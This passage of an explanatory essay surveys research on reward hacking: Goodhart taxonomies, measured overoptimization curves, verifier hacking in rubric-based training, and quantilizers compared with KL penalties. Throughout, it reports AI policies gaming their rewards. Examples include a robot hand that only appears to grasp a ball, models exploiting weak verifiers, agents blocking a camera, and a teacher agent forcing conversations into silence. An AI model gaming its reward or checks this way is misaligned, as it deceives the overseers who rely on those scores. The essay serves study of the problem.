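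Skalse and colleagues call this condition "arguably too strict", since a proxy can fail it because of a pair of policies that training would never reach. They also stress that a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. Laidlaw and co-authors later gave a less demanding definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates and uses. It considers only proxies that correlate with the gold reward under a reference policy, and calls one hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less gold reward than the reference does. If the reference robot cleans each room half the time, it earns 1.5 on average. The policy that maximizes the attic-and-bedroom proxy earns at least 2, so the proxy is not hackable by this definition.

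Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often optimizing a proxy does harm. They built small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated ones, and paired each gold reward with ten proxies at various distances from it. In 19.3% of experiments, the gold reward rose at first and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder.

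The explanation is geometric. A policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a solid with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in which to move. Suppose you are walking across a field where the gold reward increases toward the east and the proxy toward the north-east. At first, walking north-east increases both. Then you reach a wall that runs north-north-west. Following it still increases the proxy, but it takes you west, so the gold reward falls.

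Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the gold reward is at most θ. Moving from policy A to policy B could lower the gold reward exactly when

(proxy gain from A to B) / (distance from A to B) < sin θ × (the largest possible gain per unit of distance)

In the field, θ is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. Along the wall each metre gains only 0.38 metres north-east, so the rule is to stop at the wall. Early stopping prevented the fall in every experiment but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a bound on the distance to a gold reward that nobody can write down. If the bound is too small, the guarantee fails. Training short-sighted agents also made the fall less severe, which fits the results for MONA.

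Their results concern a narrower effect than the taxonomy does. With normal error, as in the 1.5 example, the expected goal keeps rising with the score, so the regressional mode never produces the fall they measure. The wall most resembles a change of regime in the extremal mode.

#### Newer theorems

Recent work focuses on the distribution of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, where it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how likely very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds the benign case, where the goal has a heavier tail than the error and optimization stays useful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) sets out to formalize all three without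 assuming that the goal and the error are independent. These regimes don't correspond to the four modes. Manheim and Garrabrant also model the regressional mode as a proxy equal to the goal plus an error, but only with normal noise. With heavy-tailed noise, optimizing the same kind of proxy can cause a loss instead of a harmless overestimate.

Other results are about what the proxy leaves out. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a weighted sum of true acceptability and a spurious component. It includes a small example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable outputs even though the reward looked predictive during training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures how many bits of information about the gold reward the proxy contains. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that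 maximizes the proxy causes a catastrophe. A companion theorem, called Goldilocks' law, shows that for any positive number of bits, some proxy lets an agent improve on present performance if its capabilities are limited enough.

### How technical papers use the labels

None of these theorems depends on the taxonomy. Skalse and colleagues mention it under related work as a list of four mechanisms, and Karwowski and colleagues cite it in half a sentence as an elaboration of Goodhart's law. Both papers build their definitions from Markov decision processes.

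There is support for the objection that the taxonomy is mostly verbal. Manheim and Garrabrant attach short models to their modes but prove no theorems about them. The modes also overlap, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that they "often occur together". The adversarial mode depends on who causes the failure, while the other three depend on how it happens, so an adversarial case is usually an example of another mode as well. For instance, the rat catchers raised the number of tails without reducing the number of rats, which is also causal Goodhart. If a metric's designers ignored one of its causes, the failure can be regressional or extremal, depending on whether that cause behaves like the noise they expected.

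Later authors have also changed the definitions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of the regressional mode and describe it as a failure of selection, although in the original version selection alone doesn't cause it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026), on AI systems that promise to follow instructions about process and then don't, presents its main theorem as a case of regressional Goodhart, which it defines as a correlation that breaks at the optimum. In the 1.5 example the correlation doesn't break, because the expected goal is half the score at every score.

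Still, the taxonomy's terms are useful. The scaling-laws paper discusses its results mode by mode. Under the adversarial mode, it warns that its scaling laws may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy, a capability its authors didn't expect their models to have. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes the modes for readers outside alignment research. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses the modes to separate harmless drift from optimization that seeks out the gap between proxy and goal. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026) still cites the taxonomy.

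Other researchers use the Goodhart taxonomy only as terminology, and newer papers now offer alternatives to it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking with a single quantity, the gap between the true objective and the proxy reward. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* treats it as a property of one component, the evaluator. The second approach is more practical for a developer trying to fix reward hacking because it narrows down which part to repair.

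## What do measured overoptimization curves predict?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, set out to measure how far a developer can optimize against a particular reward model before the results get worse, which the Goodhart taxonomy can't be used to predict. They fit simple formulas to curves of gold reward against distance from the base policy.

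### A reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve with human judges would be very expensive, because the differences are small and each point needs many comparisons. Gao and his co-authors instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The paper excludes two smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

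They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy. Reinforcement learning (RL) updates the policy step by step. The gold model scored the results of both methods, on a scale where the base policy averages 0 and the gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

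The pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. The paper's appendix includes the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, one proxy selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples it selected an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The gold model, which is only a substitute for human judgment, therefore scored the pothole answer above the correct one.

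### Two formulas

Both formulas use the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy π₀ to the optimized policy π:

d = √KL(π‖π₀)

The gold reward R is then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

RL: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how strongly further optimization pulls the gold reward down. For best-of-n nobody has to measure the divergence, because it depends only on n:

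KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, where the gold reward is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The divergence there is 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 150. At d = 3 the gold reward is down to 0.75, and the divergence is 9 nats. That takes about 22,000 samples, roughly 150 times as many as at the peak.

The RL curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, a divergence of 7.4 nats. With b = 0.4, it is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats. Underestimating b by 20% therefore nearly triples the predicted divergence at the peak, so developers can use the RL formula to decide when to stop optimizing only if they have measured b carefully.

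Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial, and chose the logarithm for RL because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient. They warn that the RL formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula predicted the gold scores accurately. Neither the influence diagrams nor the Goodhart taxonomy offers as clear an example of a prediction that could have failed and was checked. The evidence for RL is weaker, because they fitted the formula to the early part of curves they had already collected and compared the fit with the rest.

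They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. That limits the practical value of the result, because developers see only the proxy score during training.

### What moves the peak

For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the reward model's parameter count. For RL, the coefficient a stayed nearly constant and b fell as the reward model grew. The peak gold reward was therefore predictable for reward models of different sizes.

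More comparisons also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't follow a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going through the same 2,000 four times did not.

Policy size mattered less than the team expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

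At a given divergence, a KL penalty in RL raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably raise the gold reward, so it affected gold reward the same way early stopping did. In a forum discussion of the paper, Gao, posting as leogao, wrote that the gold curves for different penalties overlapped. Gao was less confident in this result than in the others because some other training settings had not produced it. A commenter argued that the equivalence must fail once the proxy is very accurate, because a higher proxy reward at the same divergence would then mean a higher gold reward. Gao guessed that runs with a strong penalty take many more steps to reach a given divergence, and that something odd happens in the extra steps.

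Divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. RL needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement, so knowing a safe limit for one method doesn't help much in setting one for the other. A policy can also diverge in ways that affect neither reward, such as by preferring one synonym over another.

The paper tentatively links the coefficients to the Goodhart taxonomy. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and the team attributes the amount by which a falls below that slope to the regressional mode, and most of b to the extremal mode. In the forum discussion, a commenter doubted that the effects separate so neatly. Gao replied that part of the regressional mode does separate neatly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

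The RL formula also implies something about iterated training, in which developers repeatedly collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward rises by

b·d·ln k

With b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, a second round adds about 0.9 and a third adds about 0.6. The calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same each round and that the distances add up, neither of which the team tested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a later analysis in which retraining slowed overoptimization, with gains that shrank from round to round. That matches the formula's direction, though not necessarily its numbers.

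### Overoptimization without a reward model

By 2024 many developers had replaced the reward model with direct alignment methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the human comparisons themselves, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization persists even without a separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL constraint. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the constraint loosened. Models with loose constraints often did best after only a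 quarter of the first pass through the data.

The RL formula, with win rates in place of gold reward, fitted these results well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula plus a constant, did about as well. The experiment therefore supports a smooth rise and fall in d more strongly than it supports the RL formula's logarithm.

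Here policy size did matter. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This conflicts less with the 2022 result than it seems to, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model. Its implied reward for an answer is a multiple of ln(π/π₀), so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

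Rafailov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the decline. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison in which the first beats the second and one in which the second beats the first. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two answers minimizes DPO's training loss. So does a policy that always gives the third answer, which no rater has seen. Real preference data cover a tiny share of possible answers, so training can shift probability to answers no rater has seen without raising the loss.

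### How much optimization a dataset can support

The 2022 paper left the effect of data size without a formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat alignment as choosing from a pool of answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and they prove that the gain over the base policy cannot exceed

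σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that an answer in the pool is relevant to a given prompt. The first half of the bound explains the early rise of the 2022 curves. For any t > 0, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives σ√(2K), a value proportional to d. A curve with infinite slope at d = 0 would break this bound, so in this model the RL formula fails near the origin, as Gao and colleagues had suspected.

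The second half of the bound implies that K should grow with ln(pM). With ten times as many comparisons, K should increase by only 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many samples. The law doesn't explain why gold reward later falls. The proofs of the achievable gain use an ideal proxy, the best possible estimate of gold reward from the data, and optimizing such an unbiased estimate doesn't lower gold reward on average. The fall has to come from errors that a real reward model makes but an ideal proxy would not.

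Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from a different model family. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) and tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 57.1% for M. But plain ln M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not separate the two. The test did favour the square root for both larger proxies when the labels had no noise. The evidence therefore supports the broad finding, that extra comparisons bring slowly diminishing returns, better than it supports the exact formula. The broad finding also held when about a third of the labels were reversed.

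### Language models as judges

Newer reward models are often language models that read two answers and write a verdict, sometimes after reasoning at length. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason with judges that only answer, using each to train policies to write stories. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched settings, the gold model rated the policy trained with the answer-only judge higher.

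Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well. Raychev and colleagues' result counts against extending that idea to reasoning judges, because in one series a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. The reasoning judges also differed from the other type in how the team trained them, so the experiment doesn't show that the reasoning itself was the cause.

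The gold scores should also be read with some caution. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. A different judge preferred the answer-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 pairs, which is close to chance. Raychev and colleagues also fitted a formula that used the sizes of the judge and policy to explain 95% of the variation across their 16 configurations. They present it as a summary of existing results, and unlike the 2022 best-of-n formula, it has not been tested on new ones.

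### Automatically checked rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically and use the result as the reward. In medicine and science, they increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model, called the verifier, checks answers against. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models judged the same answers by the same rubrics.

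With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. At each checkpoint the team measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. In the medical runs this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier showed the familiar rise and fall, peaking at training step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end. Models of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier about as much as the 7-billion model did, which fits the small effect of policy size in 2022.

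Even with the strong verifier, judges who ignored the rubric and rated overall quality preferred the original model to the trained one. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise, because the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of content. An overoptimization curve that used the panel's rubric scores as gold would not have shown this drop in judged overall quality.

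Some checker errors also do more harm than others. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Prompting alone gave 18.3% accuracy, and training with an exact checker gave 44.4%. Randomly reversing 10% of the checker's verdicts did not measurably reduce accuracy. Such reversals shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 0.8, but right answers still earn more on average. When the checker looked only at the answer's format, the model learned the format almost perfectly, but its accuracy reached only 26.0% in one run and 22.5% in another.

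This may help reconcile the evidence of hacking with *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. That paper examines whether a verifier's agreement with a better one predicts the quality of the trained policy, but not which errors cause which outcomes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which they could calculate the true reward exactly, then degraded the verifier in seven ways, such as having it check only final outcomes or apply an outdated policy. They report that an audit of the verifier before training, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of failure would follow. If others can reproduce this, developers could make forecasts based on the verifier itself, which the 2022 formulas don't provide.

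### Where the predictions stop

The 2022 coefficients come from one family of models, one kind of task and one set of training settings. A developer with a different setup has to measure new ones, which requires a gold reward. The hump is not universal either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and co-authors that identifies other possible shapes for methods such as best-of-n, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. For example, if a proxy overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so best-of-n never causes a systematic decline.

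None of the curves described here used people as the gold standard. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4, and the others used reward models or panels of language models. Raters can be wrong in the same direction every time, which is a bigger problem than the noisy labels that Aouad and colleagues tested. Gao's paper mentions a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. If the raters' approval is the gold reward, that counts as success. In the forum discussion, leogao described this gap between labels and human intent as plausibly the larger part of the difficulty in specifying what an AI system should do.

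Smooth curves are also poor at predicting sudden changes in behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* cites work by Pan and co-authors that found abrupt transitions in some RL environments. The MONA experiments, in which agents learned to block a camera, show how this could happen. Blocking the camera earns nothing extra until the agent also pushes in a second box, so the reward can jump once the agent learns the whole sequence.

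Divergence can also miss behaviour that is rare but serious. Suppose a policy matches the base policy on all but one prompt in 10,000, where it always gives a harmful answer that the base policy gives with probability e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion. The divergence on that prompt is 20 nats, but the average over all prompts is 0.002 nats, so d is about 0.04. On a curve that peaks at d = 2, this policy would look almost unchanged.

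## Did quantilization survive as the KL penalty?

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while one harmful answer becomes many times more likely. A quantilizer limits that increase for each action separately. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's summary gives the example of an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor wanted a system that would outperform a human trader without using strategies a human would almost never use.

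### The quantilizer and its guarantee

A quantilizer ranks actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of a base policy's probability. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the base policy might take.

Each action that stays in becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains. So for every action a,

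π_q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q

Suppose each action does some amount of harm, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's bound:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the base policy)/q

If a clerk does €10 of damage per task on average, a 10% quantilizer built on the clerk does at most €100 on average, however badly the designers chose the score. It reaches that limit if, for example, all the damage comes from a €1,000 mistake that the clerk makes 1% of the time, and the score ranks that mistake first. The 10% quantilizer then makes the mistake 10% of the time, which costs €100 on average, while a 1% quantilizer makes it every time.

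The optimality theorem states that no other policy with this guarantee earns a higher expected score. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, it breaks the bound when that action is the only harmful one. A policy that satisfies the bound for every possible harm must therefore keep every action within the 1/q limit. A quantilizer earns the highest expected score within that limit by raising the probability of the top-scoring actions to the limit first.

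The theorem assumes that the designers know nothing about the harm except that it is never negative and that the base policy's average harm is tolerable. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined what happens when the score also misses benefits. Suppose it misses benefits of at most c per action, and the base policy's unscored effects average no worse than −k. The quantilizer's true performance can then fall below its expected score by as much as

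k/q + c(1 − q)/q

With k = 1 and q = 10%, that is 10 if c = 0 but 28 if c = 2, because unscored benefits can offset unscored harm in the base policy's average. If the unscored harm has a limit but the unscored benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either imitating the base policy or maximizing the score, never from a quantilizer. If neither has a limit, only imitation gives any guarantee.

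The bound also applies only to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires six unusual steps in a row, each with a base probability of 1%. The base policy completes the sequence once in a trillion attempts. A 10% quantilizer that chooses each step separately could complete it once in a million attempts. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the cases that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

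Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot had to move forward but earned its score for leaning forward. Reinforcement learning on the score produced bad behaviour in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. A 1% quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of human demonstrations on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory provided a guarantee. Carey had only samples from the base policy and trained small networks to approximate the quantilizer, so the theorem did not strictly apply.

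Anyone with a language model can build a rough quantilizer by estimating the score that only a fraction q of answers exceed and then drawing answers until one exceeds it. For q = 1% this takes about 100 draws per answer. Training a model to behave this way without the repeated draws is harder, and a proponent of risk-averse AI systems called it "an open problem" in a comment thread on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought.

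### The KL-penalized optimum

In RLHF, developers usually limit the policy in a different way. They look for the policy that maximizes

E_π[r] − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

where r is the proxy reward and λ is the strength of the KL penalty. Nathan Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, derives the solution. Multiply each base probability by exp(r/λ), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

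π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z

Putting this into the definition of KL divergence and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − λ · KL(π‖π₀) = λ ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

This formula does not limit how much more likely an action can become. Suppose a harmful action has a base probability of one in a million, and the proxy mistakenly gives it a reward 20λ above all the others, which are equal. Since exp(20) is about 485 million, the harmful action gets a weight of 485, against 1 for everything else combined. The KL-penalized optimum takes it 99.8% of the time. A 1% quantilizer takes it with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

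A larger λ would reduce the 99.8%, so it is fairer to compare the two at the same divergence. A 1% quantilizer diverges from the base policy by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The policy that earns the most reward within 4.6 nats still takes the harmful action 38% of the time. A KL limit does restrict rare actions, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their rarity. To guarantee that a policy within 4.6 nats takes a given action at most 1% of the time, the base policy would need to give that action a probability of about one in 10²⁰², compared with one in 10,000 for a 1% quantilizer.

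Best-of-n, which the overoptimization experiments used, falls between a quantilizer and the KL-penalized optimum. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same harm bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. But like the KL-penalized optimum, it shifts probability smoothly towards higher scores and doesn't cut off low-scoring actions completely. Best-of-100 picks from the top 1% only about 63% of the time. By the formula used in those experiments, best-of-n's KL divergence from the base distribution is about one nat less than the quantilizer's when n is large.

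| Method | Most that any action's probability can be multiplied by | KL divergence (nats) | How often it takes the harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% quantilizer | 100 | up to 4.6 | 0.01% or less |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | up to 3.6 | 0.01% |
| Best policy within 4.6 nats | no fixed limit | 4.6 | 38% |
| KL-penalized optimum, reward gap of 20λ | no fixed limit | 13.8 | 99.8% |

Taylor's forum post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* relates the quantilizer to the KL penalty through a family of measures of the distance between two policies. KL divergence, at one end of the range the post covers, averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The measure at the other end takes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Penalizing KL divergence produces π*, and penalizing the largest ratio produces a quantilizer.

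In the post's example, an AI system can solve Sudoku puzzles but not by human methods, so it usually fails when imitating a human solver. A quantilizer based on that imitation will usually fail too, unless the penalty is very weak. A KL-penalized system may solve the puzzle, but by methods the imitation almost never uses. Such methods are harmless in Sudoku, but the quantilizer's guarantee depends on ruling them out.

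### Did the field reach quantilization by accident?

Some alignment researchers argue on forums that quantilization survived as the KL penalty. They describe a KL penalty against a pretrained model as a more elegant form of quantilization, and say engineers added it because outputs became incoherent without it, not because they were worried about alignment.

The penalty's known history is consistent with part of this. In *Lecture 10* of the textbook's accompanying course, Lambert traces the penalty to Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who used KL control to fine-tune sequence-generation models in 2017 and later applied it to dialogue. Also in 2017, John Schulman and colleagues described a version of the PPO training algorithm that doubled or halved its penalty to keep the KL divergence near a target.

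In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used such a controller in the first RLHF experiments on language models. The controller raised the multiplier by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above its target, and lowered the multiplier when the divergence was below it. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same divergence, which made them comparable. The lecture doesn't mention quantilizers in this history.

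Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, justify the penalty in Bayesian terms. They treat the base policy as a prior belief about which outputs are good and exp(r/λ) as the evidence, so π* is the updated belief. Training with the penalty approximates that belief.

Taylor's paper came before the 2017 work, so influence was possible, but this ancestry does not depend on it. Even without that influence, calling the result an accident goes too far, because the symptoms Lambert describes, such as repeated text, sudden changes of language and fluent but wrong mathematics, appear when a policy optimizes a learned reward too hard. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the penalty's main purpose in RLHF as limiting the consequences of errors in the reward model. The engineers were therefore working on the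 same problem as Taylor, a score that becomes unreliable far from familiar behaviour, even if they had garbled text in mind and not market crashes.

It is also misleading to call their solution quantilization because, although it belongs to the same mathematical family, it lacks the bound that makes a quantilizer safe. Best-of-n has that bound, so calling it quantilization is more accurate, whether or not its users had heard of Taylor. According to Carey, Nikhil Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned model of the environment, where the model's errors had the same effect as errors in a reward.

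### Rewards with heavy tails

The formula for π* works only if Z is finite. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. With such a reward, Z is infinite for every λ, so there is no KL-penalized optimum.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the base policy scores above x with probability 1/x³, so it scores above 1,000 one time in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the probability of a score above x were e⁻ˣ, which is not heavy-tailed, raising the probability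 of scores above 1,000 to 1% would give a divergence of 9.9 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the policy gets a huge proxy reward but is no more useful than the base policy.

A quantilizer doesn't avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the base policy's level as the threshold rises, so a very strict quantilizer is useless but, in this model, no worse than the base policy. Someone who knew exactly how the error was distributed could calculate the best percentile to choose. But a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* warns that small mistakes about that distribution can change the answer considerably.

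If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit. This can fail if the errors are not independent. Suppose the reward model scores excellent and terrible answers exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to middling answers, so optimizing harder eventually brings the policy back to average quality.

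Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models for heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and 16,000 answers from a chat model with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. The reward distributions looked roughly normal, except for one ambiguous case with random strings. They also searched for text that Starling would score highly. Giving the highest-scoring text as the answer 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible text, so they don't rule out heavy tails.

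Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, for example because high-error answers have features that people dislike. They also conclude that the KL penalty cannot be the only reason RLHF works, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the penalty did not raise gold reward at a given divergence.

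Designers can avoid heavy tails by capping the reward, as researchers do with Atari games when they clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a cap can create a new error, because a trading agent has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one if both exceed the cap.

### A base policy that only imitates

Even with an accurate reward, the penalty measures distance from a base policy that is usually just an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never do X but the imitator does X 1% of the time. The imitator is still good, with KL(people‖imitator) of only 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people.

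Their main theorem covers an ideal imitator that gives weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, with more weight on shorter ones. Each hypothesis has a variant in which people behave the same way until some event happens, and then maximize the reward. Until the event happens, no amount of data can distinguish the two, so their relative weights don't change. If the variant's extra instructions took 20 bits, far fewer than real ones would, it would have about a millionth of the original's weight. Once the event happened, a reinforcement learning agent could follow the variant and maximize reward from then on, adding a total of about 13.9 nats to its KL divergence from the imitator.

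More training data doesn't help much, because there are always new events that take few words to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe KL limit barely rises with data. They call quantilization closely related to KL penalties, but it would perform differently here. A 1% quantilizer over whole episodes would adopt the one-in-a-million variant at most once in 10,000 episodes on average.

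They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent built on the model played a teacher, with the unmodified model as the student. The agent earned reward when a second model rated the student's replies as positive. They gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each conversation instead of a penalty, because a constant penalty either stopped the agent from learning or became too small to matter once the agent found a high reward.

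The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then often stayed silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it on the first few empty messages. After that, silence was the likely continuation and added almost no KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, it could only partly force the silence.

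Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the 10-nat budget could correspond to behaviour seen in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that human teachers go silent even that often. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons, and to the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Making conversations longer without changing the budget didn't weaken the effect, so they advise developers to track total divergence rather than divergence per token.

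This was a small experiment with one model and a crude reward. It confirms that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, unusual behaviour with little KL divergence, but not that reward-maximizing behaviour tends to be simple, which the full theorem also requires.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, limiting KL divergence from this policy is at least as strict as setting the same limit on divergence from the people it imitates. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large model, even approximately.

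### Rounds that reset the reference

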